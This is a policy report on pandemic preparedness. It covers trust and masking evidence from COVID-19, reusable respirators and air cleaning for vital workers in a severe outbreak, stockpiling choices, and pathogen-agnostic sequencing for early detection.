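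The index's components are more informative than its total. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, a country's death ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness, but only −0.12 with exercising response plans and −0.03 with emergency response operations. The index seems to have predicted deaths mostly through its questions about governance, which a health ministry cannot change by writing a better plan. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether prediction is a fair test of these indices. A list of gaps can help a ministry decide what to fix even if it is a poor way to rank countries.

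### Trust in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022) is the best-known study of trust in the pandemic. It covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 and uses modeled estimates of infections instead of reported cases. It examines separately how many people caught the virus and what share of them died.

The researchers first adjusted for factors that governments could do little about in a crisis. For infections, these included the season, national income, population density and the share of people living near sea level. For deaths among the infected, they adjusted for age, which mattered most, and for body weight, smoking and air pollution. They then compared the remaining differences in infections and deaths with 28 measures, including preparedness scores, hospital beds, health spending, corruption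 and trust.

Countries' preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or deaths, but trust was clearly associated with fewer infections. Trust in other people here means the share of survey respondents who said that most people can be trusted. If the association is causal, raising this share to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40 percent of infections worldwide (uncertainty range 24 to 51 percent), and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent. Neither kind of trust predicted what share of infected people died, which makes sense if trust works by changing how people behave before they catch the virus.

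A comparison of countries cannot show that the association is causal. Countries where people had little trust in each other also tended to have more inequality and corruption. The team tested each factor separately, so the association with trust may partly reflect the other two. Some of the surveys date from as late as 2021, so governments that controlled the virus well may have earned trust by doing so. National averages also cannot show whether the more trusting people within a country avoided infection more often.

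It is also uncertain how trust might have reduced infections. Trust predicted higher vaccination rates in richer countries, but it was already associated with fewer infections in October 2020, before there were vaccines. Lower corruption predicted larger cuts in people's movements, but the study reports no such link for trust. If trust did reduce early infections, it must have done so mainly through behavior the study did not measure well, such as wearing masks or staying home when ill.

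Other research gives some support. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality where social trust was higher. Its trust data came from surveys conducted from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic cannot have influenced the answers. Bollyky and colleagues also cite surveys of individuals' trust and behavior in earlier epidemics. People in Liberia who trusted their government were more likely to follow its advice on Ebola, and surveys in Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland found the same during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Trust therefore probably reduced infections, but the 40 percent figure does not predict what a campaign to build trust could achieve.

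### Masks in 600 villages

Surveys greatly overstate how many people wear masks. In a telephone survey in April 2020, more than 80 percent of Bangladeshis said they wore one. Observers at 1,441 public places saw 51 percent of people wearing masks in May and 26 percent in June, nearly a quarter of them improperly. In rural Kenya, 88 percent of people said they wore masks in public, but only 10 percent did.

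Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, tested whether a campaign could increase mask wearing and reduce infections among 342,183 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. They paired similar villages and randomly chose one from each pair for an eight-week campaign. Staff brought free cloth or surgical masks to people's homes and explained why masks mattered. Local leaders wore masks and encouraged others to do so, and promoters stopped people in public who had none. In the campaign villages, 42.3 percent of people wore masks properly, compared with 13.3 percent in the comparison villages.

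The effect on infections was smaller and less certain. The researchers asked people about symptoms and took blood from those who reported some and agreed to a test. In the comparison villages, 0.76 percent of adults had both symptoms and antibodies to the virus, against 0.68 percent in the campaign villages. After adjustment, the reduction was about 9 percent, though the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to 18 percent. With surgical masks, the reduction was 11 percent overall and 35 percent among people aged 60 or over. The result for cloth masks was too imprecise to tell whether they helped.

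*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2022) found only 20 fewer cases in the campaign villages than in the comparison villages, 1,086 against 1,106. The rates differed more because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the campaign villages and only 156,938 in the comparison villages. Chance would hardly ever produce such a gap in enrollment between matched villages. The staff who enrolled people knew which villages would get masks, and they recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the comparison villages.

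The unequal numbers alone probably do not explain the result. They could only do so if the roughly 13,600 extra people in the campaign villages had practically no symptomatic infections, and Chikina and colleagues concede that such a large difference may be unlikely.

Their other objection, about symptom reporting, is harder to answer. Only people who reported symptoms could have a blood test, and the samples tested positive at the same rate in both groups. The difference in infection rates therefore came from fewer people reporting symptoms in the campaign villages. Masks would have that effect if they blocked COVID-19 and other respiratory infections equally well. But people might also have been less inclined to report symptoms to the organization that had just given them free masks. The trial is strong evidence that a campaign can triple mask wearing, but it is quite uncertain how many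 infections this one prevented.

### What a mask trial measures

An N95 respirator must stop at least 95 percent of test particles in a laboratory, and the results of village trials don't change that measurement. The cloth masks in one such trial, in Bangladesh, filtered only 37 percent, according to *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a 2023 review of trials by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The review concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to how many people get a flu-like or COVID-like illness.

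The community trials mostly measured the effect of giving people masks or urging people to wear them, which can be small even if masks work. Suppose a mask halves the wearer's risk. If a campaign persuades 29 more people in every 100 to wear one, infections fall by about 14 percent, without counting any benefit to others. If it persuades only five more, infections fall by 2.5 percent, which most trials would be too small to detect. A trial could therefore produce much the same result whether the masks were useless or too few people were persuaded to wear them, though many readers took the findings to mean that masks do not work.

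Abaluck makes this argument in *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management*, where he says earlier studies probably did not increase mask wearing. He has an interest in distinguishing his trial from the others, but the arithmetic supports him. It also means that his own 9 percent is the effect of getting 29 more people in every 100 to wear a mask in public, rather than the effect of a mask itself. Most of those masks would have fitted more loosely than a respirator.

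Filtration tests do not measure whether people will wear a respirator for a whole shift, or whether they will take it off at home and catch the virus there. Planners need laboratory and fit tests to choose the equipment, and field trials to learn how to get people to use it.

### The advice against masks

Early in 2020, many health authorities told healthy people not to wear masks. On February 29, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged Americans on Twitter to stop buying them. He wrote in the same tweet that masks did not protect the general public and that a shortage among health workers would put communities at risk. CDC changed its advice on April 3 and recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. WHO did not recommend masks for the public until June.

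WHO said it did not recommend masks for the public because there was no evidence from randomized trials in communities and because masks might give people a false sense of security. The lack of trial evidence was a weak reason to withhold a cheap precaution, especially since cloth masks did not reduce hospitals' supplies. Abaluck and colleagues later tested the concern about false security. In villages with a mask campaign, 29.2 percent of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24.1 percent in villages without one, so masks did not make people careless.

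Adams's message mentioned the mask shortage openly, so it does not fit the common criticism that officials lost the public's trust by hiding the shortage. His mistake was to add that masks were no use to the public, which was hard to reconcile with nurses' urgent need for them. The criticism fits France better, where the Senate inquiry concluded that the government had knowingly concealed the shortage during the crisis. It would take repeated surveys to show how that concealment affected trust.

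*Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who rated the CDC's work excellent or good in Gallup polls fell from 64 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in 2021. Gallup has no figure for 2020, so these polls cannot separate the effect of the change in mask advice from the effects of lockdowns, school closures or the presidential election.

Positive ratings of CDC among Republicans and people who lean Republican fell from 70 to 16 percent. If they made up about 45 percent of adults, their decline accounts for the whole national decline. Everyone had received the same advice on masks, so if the reversal had offended people in general, CDC's ratings should have fallen among Democrats too. The ratings also measured performance rather than trust. *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation,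 reports that trust in CDC's health recommendations was 74 percent in February 2022 and stayed near that level until 2025. The reversal on masks may have hurt CDC's reputation with some people and given its opponents an argument, but there is little evidence that it caused a general collapse of trust.

### What got people to wear masks

The trial in Bangladesh provides firmer evidence on how to increase mask wearing. Staff delivered masks to homes only in the first week, yet mask wearing hardly fell over the following ten weeks. Three to four months after the campaign, it was still 10 percentage points higher than in the comparison villages. The researchers estimated that a larger campaign would cost about $1.50 a person.

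Reminding people in public to wear masks accounted for about 19 of the 29 percentage points by which mask-wearing rose. This estimate comes from comparison with a first pilot study, in which the team provided free masks, information and the example of local leaders but no public reminders. The team did not randomize this comparison, so the exact share is uncertain. In randomized tests of several cheaper methods, text messages twice a week, verbal promises, rewards for villages and appeals to protect others made no measurable difference.

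Most of the policymakers and health specialists whom the team asked for predictions wrongly expected text messages, promises and rewards to work and in-person reminders to add nothing. Britain's wartime gas mask posters had also been ineffective.

Seeing other people wear masks may also have helped, though the trial did not measure this effect separately. Mask wearing rose most in mosques, by 37 percentage points. Promoters were present there at Friday prayers, and people could see whether their neighbors were wearing masks.

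The evidence for using local messengers comes mainly from Ebola outbreaks. Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for sick people. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams working with WHO made people more willing to accept vaccine trials. Bollyky and colleagues credit such work with rebuilding trust and helping to end the epidemic. Other measures were also in place, so nobody knows how much the messengers contributed.

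There is even less evidence that admitting uncertainty helps. Bollyky and colleagues recommend giving people accurate information early, even when it is limited, but they did not test this. The argument for it rests largely on what happens when officials don't do it, as when CDC failed to warn the public about coincidental deaths in the 1976 swine flu campaign. In February 2020, officials could have said that hospitals needed the available masks first and that nobody yet knew whether healthy people should wear them. The new advice in April would then have updated their earlier statements without contradicting them.

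### Trust in 2025 and 2026

Trust in the CDC did fall sharply later. In spring 2025, 77 percent of Americans trusted its health recommendations, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. A year later 50 percent did, and only 12 percent trusted them "a great deal". Trust fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 percent. Between the two surveys, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced much of the CDC's leadership and narrowed its vaccine recommendations. Gallup's September 2026 poll put the agency's job rating at 26 percent, the lowest on record.

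Poll results vary with the question. In January 2026, 55 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans told KFF (2026), a health research organization, that they trusted CDC for vaccine information. Two months later, the Harvard poll found more trust among Republicans than among Democrats for health recommendations in general. An earlier KFF poll is more relevant to an attack. WYDaily's *Nonpartisan Poll Finds 'Remarkably Low' Trust in Federal Health Agencies* (2025) reported its finding that fewer than half of Americans had confidence in federal agencies' ability to respond to outbreaks.

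People trust local sources of health information more than national ones. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 66 percent trusted their state health department and 70 percent their local one, though both figures had fallen by more than ten points in a year. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that confidence in people's own doctors and other health care providers has stayed high while confidence in national health institutions has declined. Doctors and local officials would therefore be better messengers than the CDC in an outbreak, but only if they received reliable information and supplies within days.

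These percentages are not forecasts of compliance. Some people who distrust CDC would wear a respirator if their neighbors were dying, and some who trust it would not get around to wearing one. In the swine flu campaign, far more people said they intended to get the vaccine than had received it when the program stopped. The polls do suggest that a large group would distrust federal advice whichever party was in power, since the two parties' views of CDC have moved in opposite directions when the government changed.

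A deliberate outbreak would probably be harder to explain to the public than COVID-19 was. Investigators would keep some evidence secret, as the government did with its intelligence on smallpox in 2003. The attackers, or a hostile state with no part in the attack, could spread false stories about where the disease came from or what the vaccine does. Many Americans would be receptive to such stories. AP's *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026) found that majorities of Americans already had little or no trust in federal information about elections, foreign affairs and the environment.

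The Global Health Security Index gave the United States a perfect score for risk communication in 2019, but that score evidently did not measure whether people would believe what they heard. The 2021 edition added questions about disinformation. Federal officials cannot quickly repair public trust, but they can agree in advance with state and local health departments on who will speak and what they will say. They can also tell people on the first day of an emergency which parts of their advice may change and why, making it harder to present a later change as proof that they lied.

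## Reusable respirators and clean air for vital workers

Governments have seldom managed to get a whole population to wear masks. A narrower plan covers only the people who must leave home to keep food, water, power and hospitals going, and whose employers can require masks. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, describes what these workers would need against a deadly airborne disease that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The plan combines reusable respirators, which are rubber half-masks with replaceable filters, with machines that clean the air at work.

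### RAND's fast-spreading pathogen

Patel and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 16 million vital workers. They started from a federal advisory council's 2007 count of 17 million critical workers, 12 million of them in the most critical group. They adjusted both numbers for growth in the labor force and chose a figure between the two. They aim to keep more than half of these workers well for 130 days, which allows 100 days to develop a vaccine and 30 to supply it to everyone. They call the 50 percent threshold arbitrary.

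The scenario combines a nearly worst-case disease with a nearly best-case response. The disease kills everyone who catches it and can spread before symptoms appear. Officials recognize the danger at the first death, which comes soon after the first case, and act at once. Everyone except vital workers stays home and has food delivered. Vital workers always wear their respirators indoors at work, and none miss work out of fear or to care for their families. These assumptions are meant to test whether the equipment could work at all, not to predict how people would behave.

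Even a strict lockdown would not slow the disease enough for the vaccine to arrive in time. The researchers assume that infections double every 3.43 days, as they did in China's Hubei province after the lockdown of January 2020. Growing from one infected vital worker to 8 million takes about 23 doublings, or 3.43 × log2(8,000,000) = 79 days, and the vaccine would come at least 51 days too late. An attacker could also infect many people at once. If 1,000 vital workers caught the disease on the first day, infections would reach 8 million in only 44 days.

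The formula is crude, since an epidemic slows down as fewer people remain to infect. It also implies, though the RAND study does not mention this, that defenders could delay the halfway point until day 130 without completely stopping the disease from spreading among workers. They would only have to lengthen the doubling time from 3.43 days to 5.7, or to 10 days if the outbreak began with 1,000 simultaneous infections.

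### How much protection a worker needs

Respirators give inward protection by filtering the air a worker breathes in. One with a protection factor of 200 lets in one particle in 200. If the worker is infected, a respirator can also give outward protection by filtering the air they breathe out. Most older reusable respirators release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, so protecting others requires adding a filter or switching to a valveless model. Air cleaning removes or inactivates pathogens that reach the room. One equivalent air change per hour eliminates about 63 percent of them in an hour, and three per hour eliminate about 95 percent, if no more are released.

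Patel and colleagues treat a workplace as one well-mixed room, much like a crowded air-raid shelter. The average worker then inhales no more than one infectious dose over the outbreak if:

inward factor × outward factor × air changes per hour ≥ (infectious people per cubic meter × pathogens each one releases per hour × cubic meters breathed per hour × hours worked) ÷ infectious dose

The researchers' highest-risk workers include an emergency responder who spends 100 hours in spaces with one infectious person per 10 cubic meters, and a hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours with one per 100 cubic meters. Both breathe one cubic meter of air an hour. Multiplying the number of infectious people per cubic meter by the breathing rate and the hours of exposure gives 10 for both workers (0.1 × 1 × 100 and 0.01 × 1 × 1,000). The researchers assume that an infectious person releases 10,000 live pathogens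 an hour and that one is enough to infect someone. The required protection is therefore 10 × 10,000, or 100,000 per hour.

Respirators with a factor of 200 in each direction provide a combined factor of 200 × 200 = 40,000, so reaching 100,000 requires another 100,000 ÷ 40,000 = 2.5 air changes an hour. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion from measles. It estimates that a measles patient in an ordinary workplace infects at most one person about every four minutes. Respirators with a factor of 100 in each direction would lengthen that to 40,000 minutes, or about four weeks of continuous exposure.

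RAND's plan calls for 16 million respirators, one for each worker. For air cleaning, it allows each worker 100 square meters of floor space under a three-meter ceiling, or 4.8 billion cubic meters in total. Ten million makeshift cleaners, built from box fans and filters and each delivering 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour, could clean that volume 2.5 times an hour. If the government bought everything within a year, the study assumes it would pay $50 per respirator and $100 per cleaner, for a total of $1.8 billion. If it spread the purchases over three to five years, the assumed prices fall to $25 and $50, and the total to $900 million. Neither total includes storage or replacing expired parts.

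### When fit and wear fall short

The factor of 200 comes from a laboratory study in which people wore respirators while imitating work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigns half-masks a factor of only 10. The two figures are compatible because 200 is a kind of average, while OSHA's figure approximates the minimum protection that 95 percent of wearers should get. Planners who want protection that nearly everyone can count on should use 10.

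RAND did not run its equation with OSHA's figure, but applying that factor of 10 in both directions gives a combined protection factor of 100. The highest-risk setting would then need 1,000 air changes an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Hospital isolation rooms typically have about 12 an hour. OSHA's figure covers only inward protection, and the outward factor of 200 is based on the assumption that a valveless mask leaks no more outward than inward.

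Workers also have to keep their respirators on. If someone wears a respirator with a protection factor of 200 for 90 percent of their time in contaminated air, the effective factor is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/200), or about 9.6. This calculation is not RAND's either. Going without the mask for 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift would therefore cancel most of the benefit of an excellent seal. Wearing it 99 percent of the time would raise the factor to 67. If infected workers did the same, about 22 air changes would be enough.

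The timing of mask breaks also matters. If everyone takes their masks off for the same 10 percent of the day, such as at a shared lunch, masks reduce exposure by a factor of only about 10, counting the filtering of both exhaled and inhaled air. If their breaks fall at unrelated times, the factor is about 92. A safe place to eat, preferably outdoors, could therefore protect workers more than a better filter would.

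A few bad seals have a similar effect. Patel and colleagues reason correctly that the ordinary average of the protection factors must be at least as high as the geometric average of 200, but the average dose depends on average leakage, which comes mostly from the worst fits. If 95 workers have a factor of 200 and five have a factor of 10, those five inhale more than the other 95 combined, and the effective factor for the group drops to about 103. The limit of one infectious dose, if met only on average, would also still infect about 63 percent of the workers in that setting, because some people inhale more than the average and some less. Lowering that share to 50 percent would take 3.6 air changes instead of 2.5.

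Other assumptions make the requirement too strict for most situations. Infected people are assumed to shed the imagined pathogen as fast as the most infectious measles patients shed measles, and the pathogen is assumed to infect at as small a dose as Q fever and survive like anthrax spores. The researchers are not confident that this combination is biologically possible. Most workplaces also carry far less risk than an ambulance. A warehouse worker who spends 100 hours with one infectious person per 1,000 cubic meters needs total protection equivalent to only 1,000 air changes per hour. Even if respirators reduced the pathogen in exhaled and inhaled air by only a factor of 10 each, 10 actual air changes per hour would be enough.

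The plan is therefore most plausible for workers in spacious places and least plausible for ambulance crews and hospital staff. These crews and staff could use full-face masks, which have an assigned protection factor of 50, or powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or facepiece and have factors starting at 25. But few models of either kind also filter exhaled air.

Workers staying home could make the plan fail before infection does. The Federation of American Scientists cites a federal projection that up to 40 percent of workers might stay away in an extreme pandemic. If that many did, sickness would only have to remove another 10 percent of the workforce to halve it. Good equipment might persuade some frightened people to come in, a benefit RAND's model leaves out.

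### Wearing a rubber mask for months

Wearers can check the seal of a reusable respirator more easily than that of an N95. They cover the filters and try to breathe in, and if the mask fits, no air enters. Patel and colleagues report that at least some models fit most people on the first try, but still consider it ideal to test everyone. They recommend buying enough equipment to fit-test all 16 million workers within a week. At 15 minutes a test, that would require about 71,000 testers working eight hours a day. Beards break the seal, as Israel discovered in 1990, so some workers would need loose-fitting powered respirators, which are more expensive and can be noisy.

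Evidence on comfort is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which workers preferred reusable respirators to N95s in risky environments, and notes that health workers' unions asked for them during COVID-19. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), one speaker called heat stress a substantial barrier to wearing either kind of mask in milking parlors and suggested powered respirators instead. Health workers have accepted even military-style full-face masks in sessions of up to 40 minutes, but that is weak evidence that they would tolerate them through months of an epidemic.

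Rubber masks also muffle speech, usually more than N95s do, though some models have a thin disc that transmits the voice. Muffled speech can be dangerous in an operating room or a power plant's control room, where someone might mishear an instruction. Meat plants are so loud that workers already shout, which releases more particles, according to Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*. Workers who can't be heard through a mask are likely to pull it down.

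Few hospitals had adopted reusable respirators before COVID-19. In a 2015 survey of 289 decision-makers at health facilities, cited by Mulhall and colleagues, 6 percent said their facility stocked them and 67 percent said it stocked N95s. Half gave no clear answer about reusable respirators, so the true share may have been higher. The Strategic National Stockpile bought 375,000 reusable respirators in 2021 and sent out 96,000 while it collected opinions on a wider program. Some hospitals have since used them successfully.

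Cleaning is one reason hospitals hesitate to adopt reusable respirators. Soap or disinfectant wipes will inactivate a coronavirus, but some other hospital germs survive such light cleaning. This matters less if each worker keeps the same mask. According to the Federation of American Scientists, early federal results indicate that staff can disinfect the masks safely. Most hospitals in California and New York still fill their legally required reserves with disposables, even though reusable masks would probably cost less. The federation blames slow purchasing reviews.

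Federal rules normally require an employer who hands out reusable respirators to run a full program of medical evaluations, fit tests and training. OSHA has proposed dropping the medical evaluation for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026). The proposal apparently doesn't exempt reusable half-masks, so it could give employers another reason to choose disposables. The Federation of American Scientists wants OSHA to announce in advance which rules it would relax in a pandemic.

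Patel and colleagues propose two tests that would answer many of these doubts. Researchers would give respirators to a random sample of untrained workers and measure protection in both directions. They would also equip some isolated military barracks with respirators and air cleaners, leave others without, and track ordinary infections such as influenza in both. If outbreaks still spread through the equipped barracks, the plan would need reworking. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence in the plan's favor, because seasonal viruses are much less contagious than the imagined pathogen.

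### Four ways to clean the air

Portable filters are the easiest to buy or build, and they add nothing harmful to the air. In tests, high-efficiency filters have cut airborne levels of the COVID-19 virus by up to 99 percent. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* describes a British trial that compared infections in 48 nursing homes given filters with infections in 47 others between 2021 and 2024. But among more than 1,100 residents, the researchers found no reduction in winter respiratory infections.

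Joseph Allen, a Harvard specialist in indoor air, objected that nobody could tell how often the machines had been running. The University of Bristol, which ran the trial, reported high compliance, but its researchers never visited the homes. As with village mask campaigns, the trial measured the effect of supplying the equipment rather than the effect of running it all day. A filter in the corner also cannot clean the breath that passes directly from a resident to a caregiver bending over the bed. RAND's model assumes that the air in a room is well mixed, which leaves out such close contact, so workers who spend their shifts near other people depend more on their respirators.

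Ventilation works in much the same way, by replacing indoor air with outdoor air. It requires no new invention, and opening a window costs nothing in mild weather. But large buildings can bring in only as much outdoor air as their fans and ducts allow, and heating or cooling that air is expensive. Upgrading the fans and ducts also takes longer than plugging in a filter.

For both methods, the number of air changes per hour doesn't account for crowding. At 2.5 changes an hour, a worker with 100 square meters of floor gets 750 cubic meters of clean air an hour, but a worker with 10 square meters gets only 75. Mulhall and colleagues want at least ten times as much clean air per person as the current best standard, ASHRAE 241, requires, because ASHRAE designed it for diseases about as contagious as COVID-19. A crowded food plant would need far more machines per cubic meter than RAND's average.

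Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates pathogens instead of removing them. Conventional lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers aim them at the upper part of a room, where air currents carry pathogens into the beam. This method has been used for decades, mainly against tuberculosis, and CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) recommends germicidal ultraviolet alongside filtration. Hospitals in Winnipeg and British Columbia have signed letters of intent to test a fan-assisted version throughout their buildings, according to CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026). The announcement cites reductions in airborne pathogens of up to 99.7 percent, and the pilots are meant to test whether fewer people fall ill as a result.

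Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, which hardly penetrates beyond the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. They can therefore shine on a whole occupied room, including the air between two people talking, which a filter in the corner cannot reach. Laboratory results are strong, but there is much less evidence on infections in real buildings or on many years of exposure. The lamps can also produce ozone, so rooms still need some ventilation. Few workplaces have them, and Mulhall and colleagues expect that in a crisis employers would have to rely on upper-room lamps, filters and ventilation instead.

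Glycol vapor might be the quickest way to treat a large amount of space. Triethylene glycol, which gas companies use to dry natural gas, appears to inactivate airborne microbes at between 0.1 and 1 milligram per cubic meter. *The Four Pillars* estimates that the United States makes about 80,000 tonnes a year and that a building would use between 0.5 and 30 grams per cubic meter a year, depending largely on ventilation. By those figures, RAND's 4.8 billion cubic meters would need between roughly 900 and 51,000 tonnes over 130 days, while the country would produce about 28,000. The supply could be ample or cover little more than half the need, and diverting it might interfere with gas production, which is also vital.

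The safety of glycol vapors is also uncertain. *The Four Pillars* describes triethylene glycol as seemingly very safe to breathe but asks for more studies. Patel and colleagues say only that such vapors would pose no "immediate severe health threat" in a crisis. That assurance may be enough for a few months' use against a lethal disease, but it is a weak basis for putting vapor into every workplace beforehand. For now, filters and ventilation are better purchases, along with upper-room lamps where ceilings are high enough. Research funding could change this ranking, and SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) reports that the federal government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air.

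### Central warehouses or workplace cupboards

A central stockpile can send respirators wherever an outbreak is worst, and a few specialists can maintain it, but delivery takes longer. If infections double every 3.43 days, they grow about fourfold during each week of transit. The Strategic National Stockpile also normally waits for states to request supplies, and the states then decide who gets them. Patel and colleagues think Congress or the president would have to reserve respirators for vital workers, in that stockpile or a separate one.

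*The Four Pillars* sets a target of getting respirators to most critical workers within 24 hours. One reader replied that, during a national emergency, officials would have to store them in the right places, know exactly where to send them, find enough people to move them and prevent theft. Another answered that the Defense Department's logistics agency could do it. Even so, the target would be much easier to meet if the respirators were already at the workers' workplaces.

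The Federation of American Scientists wants employers that receive federal preparedness money to keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker. It estimates the cost at about $3 per worker a year. Each respirator is about the size of a large coffee mug, so a workplace with fewer than 50 people could keep its supply in a cardboard box. Workers could try on their respirators, learn to use them and wear them on days with heavy wildfire smoke. Regular use, similar to the Finnish practice of using shelters as storerooms, would reveal missing sizes and perished straps before an emergency. Employers could also pay a distributor to hold the stock, or buy an option on future production, though an option would leave workers unprotected until the factory delivered.

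Local stocks have weaknesses too. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* stresses the importance of knowing which models employees have passed a fit test with, and that list changes as staff come and go. A small local stock is also harder to test than a warehouse's. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) reports that NIOSH, the federal institute that approves respirators, suggests taking 40 at random from each production lot for laboratory tests, which is more than a water plant with 50 employees can spare.

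A mixed system would avoid most of these problems. Each worker would have a fitted mask and a first set of filters at work, and a central reserve would hold spare filters, unusual sizes and samples from every lot for testing. Hospitals could adopt this system first, since Patel and colleagues suggest that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, make 100 days of respiratory protection a condition of payment.

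### Stocks and rules in late 2026

The country has far fewer reusable respirators than any of these plans require. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that 27 million vital workers, many more than RAND's 16 million, would need about 33 million reusable or powered respirators (90 percent range: 16 to 65 million) in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Hospitals, the military and the national stockpile have about 1.5 million. Including those in factories, shops and private workplaces brings the total to 7.1 million, but officials would have to find these additional respirators and persuade their owners to give them up.

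*The Four Pillars* reports that two federal departments bought another 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024. If all of them still work and are available to vital workers, they would cover about a sixth of RAND's requirement. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (2024) proposed a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, just over 1 percent of the number RAND recommended a year later.

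Federal activity in 2026 has mostly concerned disposable respirators and regulations. In June, the military's Defense Health Agency asked companies how they would store, rotate and ship up to 9 million N95s within 72 hours (*Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies*, 2026). This was a request for information, not an order. In April, the FDA (2026) issued draft guidance on applying its rules to approved respirators, including reusable ones. The health department also planned to finalize standards for a new class of powered respirators that might suit hospitals better, according to the AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists.

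Progress may be slow partly because much of the federal biodefense budget is reserved for drugs and vaccines, as rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues. Another reason is that reusable respirators last so long that manufacturers get few repeat orders. New production would take months to build up, and hospitals might have little time, as the depleted N95 reserve showed in 2020.

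The existing stock of respirators could still protect the people who make more of them. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that about 270,000 reusable or powered respirators would equip the workers needed to produce and deliver protective equipment and to supply the necessary power and communications. The national stockpile probably has around 440,000. RAND likewise recommends supplying this group first, but officials would need a list of these workers and their workplaces before an outbreak began.

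## Early detection and fast vaccines

Vital workers can put on their respirators, and vaccine makers can start work against a new pathogen, only after someone has noticed the outbreak. In their plan for those workers, Patel and colleagues assume that officials recognize the danger at the first death. They also consider a second scenario, in which a "silent" disease spreads for months before anyone falls visibly ill and only a laboratory could give warning of it.

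### What a week of warning is worth

While an outbreak grows at a steady rate, every week of delay multiplies the number of infections by 2^(7/d), where d is the doubling time in days. Suppose infections double every 3.5 days and officials act when 80,000 people have been infected. A week earlier the number was 20,000, and two weeks earlier it was 5,000. Hospitals that could cope with 5,000 cases might collapse under 80,000. Officials lose the benefit of a warning two weeks earlier if they spend those weeks arguing about what it means.

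In Patel and colleagues' scenario, infections with the silent disease double every 1.6 days, growing about 21-fold in a week. They took that rate from China after its COVID-19 restrictions ended in December 2022, and they are unsure whether a disease without symptoms could spread so fast. If one did, a single infection would grow to half the US population in 44 days. Slower silent epidemics have happened. HIV was infecting people by 1959, but doctors did not report an unusual cluster of immune failure until 1981.

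### From a sewage sample to an alarm

Most disease tests look for a pathogen chosen in advance. PCR, the method behind most laboratory tests for COVID-19, often misses new pathogens because its probes bind only to a known sequence, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Even a hospital panel that covers 22 common respiratory infections would probably detect a new virus only if it closely resembled one of them.

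Pathogen-agnostic detection can find a new pathogen even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Technicians first collect sewage from a city or from the machines that grind up airplane waste, or they swab volunteers' noses. One sewage sample can cover a million people, but nearly all the genetic material in it comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. Virus makes up a far larger share of the genetic material in a swab from an infected person.

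The laboratory then sequences all the genetic material in the sample, a method called metagenomic sequencing. A machine reads billions of short DNA fragments (each called a "read"), including DNA copies of any RNA. Software filters out what is normally found at that site and flags sequences that match nothing known, become more common from day to day, or show signs of genetic engineering. Sequencing errors also create unfamiliar sequences, but random errors seldom produce the same one several days in a row.

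People then have to work out what a flagged sequence is. They can retest the sample, check other sites, and develop a PCR test for the new sequence, which is much cheaper to run widely. Officials can't sensibly decide what to do until this work is done, and they can't determine how dangerous the disease is from sequencing alone.

### How much sequencing a silent disease requires

Patel and colleagues want an alarm at least a week before half the population is infected. With a doubling time of 1.6 days, that means catching the disease at about 2.4 percent, which they tighten to 1 percent. They count a pathogen as detected when one 100-letter stretch of its genome turns up 100 times in a day. The expected number of sightings is:

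share of people infected when sampled × pathogen's share of all reads if everyone were infected × share of its reads that contain the stretch × total reads per day

Processing wastewater takes two days, so technicians would have collected the sample when only 0.42 percent of people were infected. The researchers assume that the pathogen would account for one read in 10,000 if everyone had it, and that about one in 380 of those reads would contain the stretch. The laboratory therefore needs 100 ÷ (0.0042 × 0.0001 × 1/380), or about 90 billion reads a day. By the same method, it would need 515 million longer reads a day from nasal swabs.

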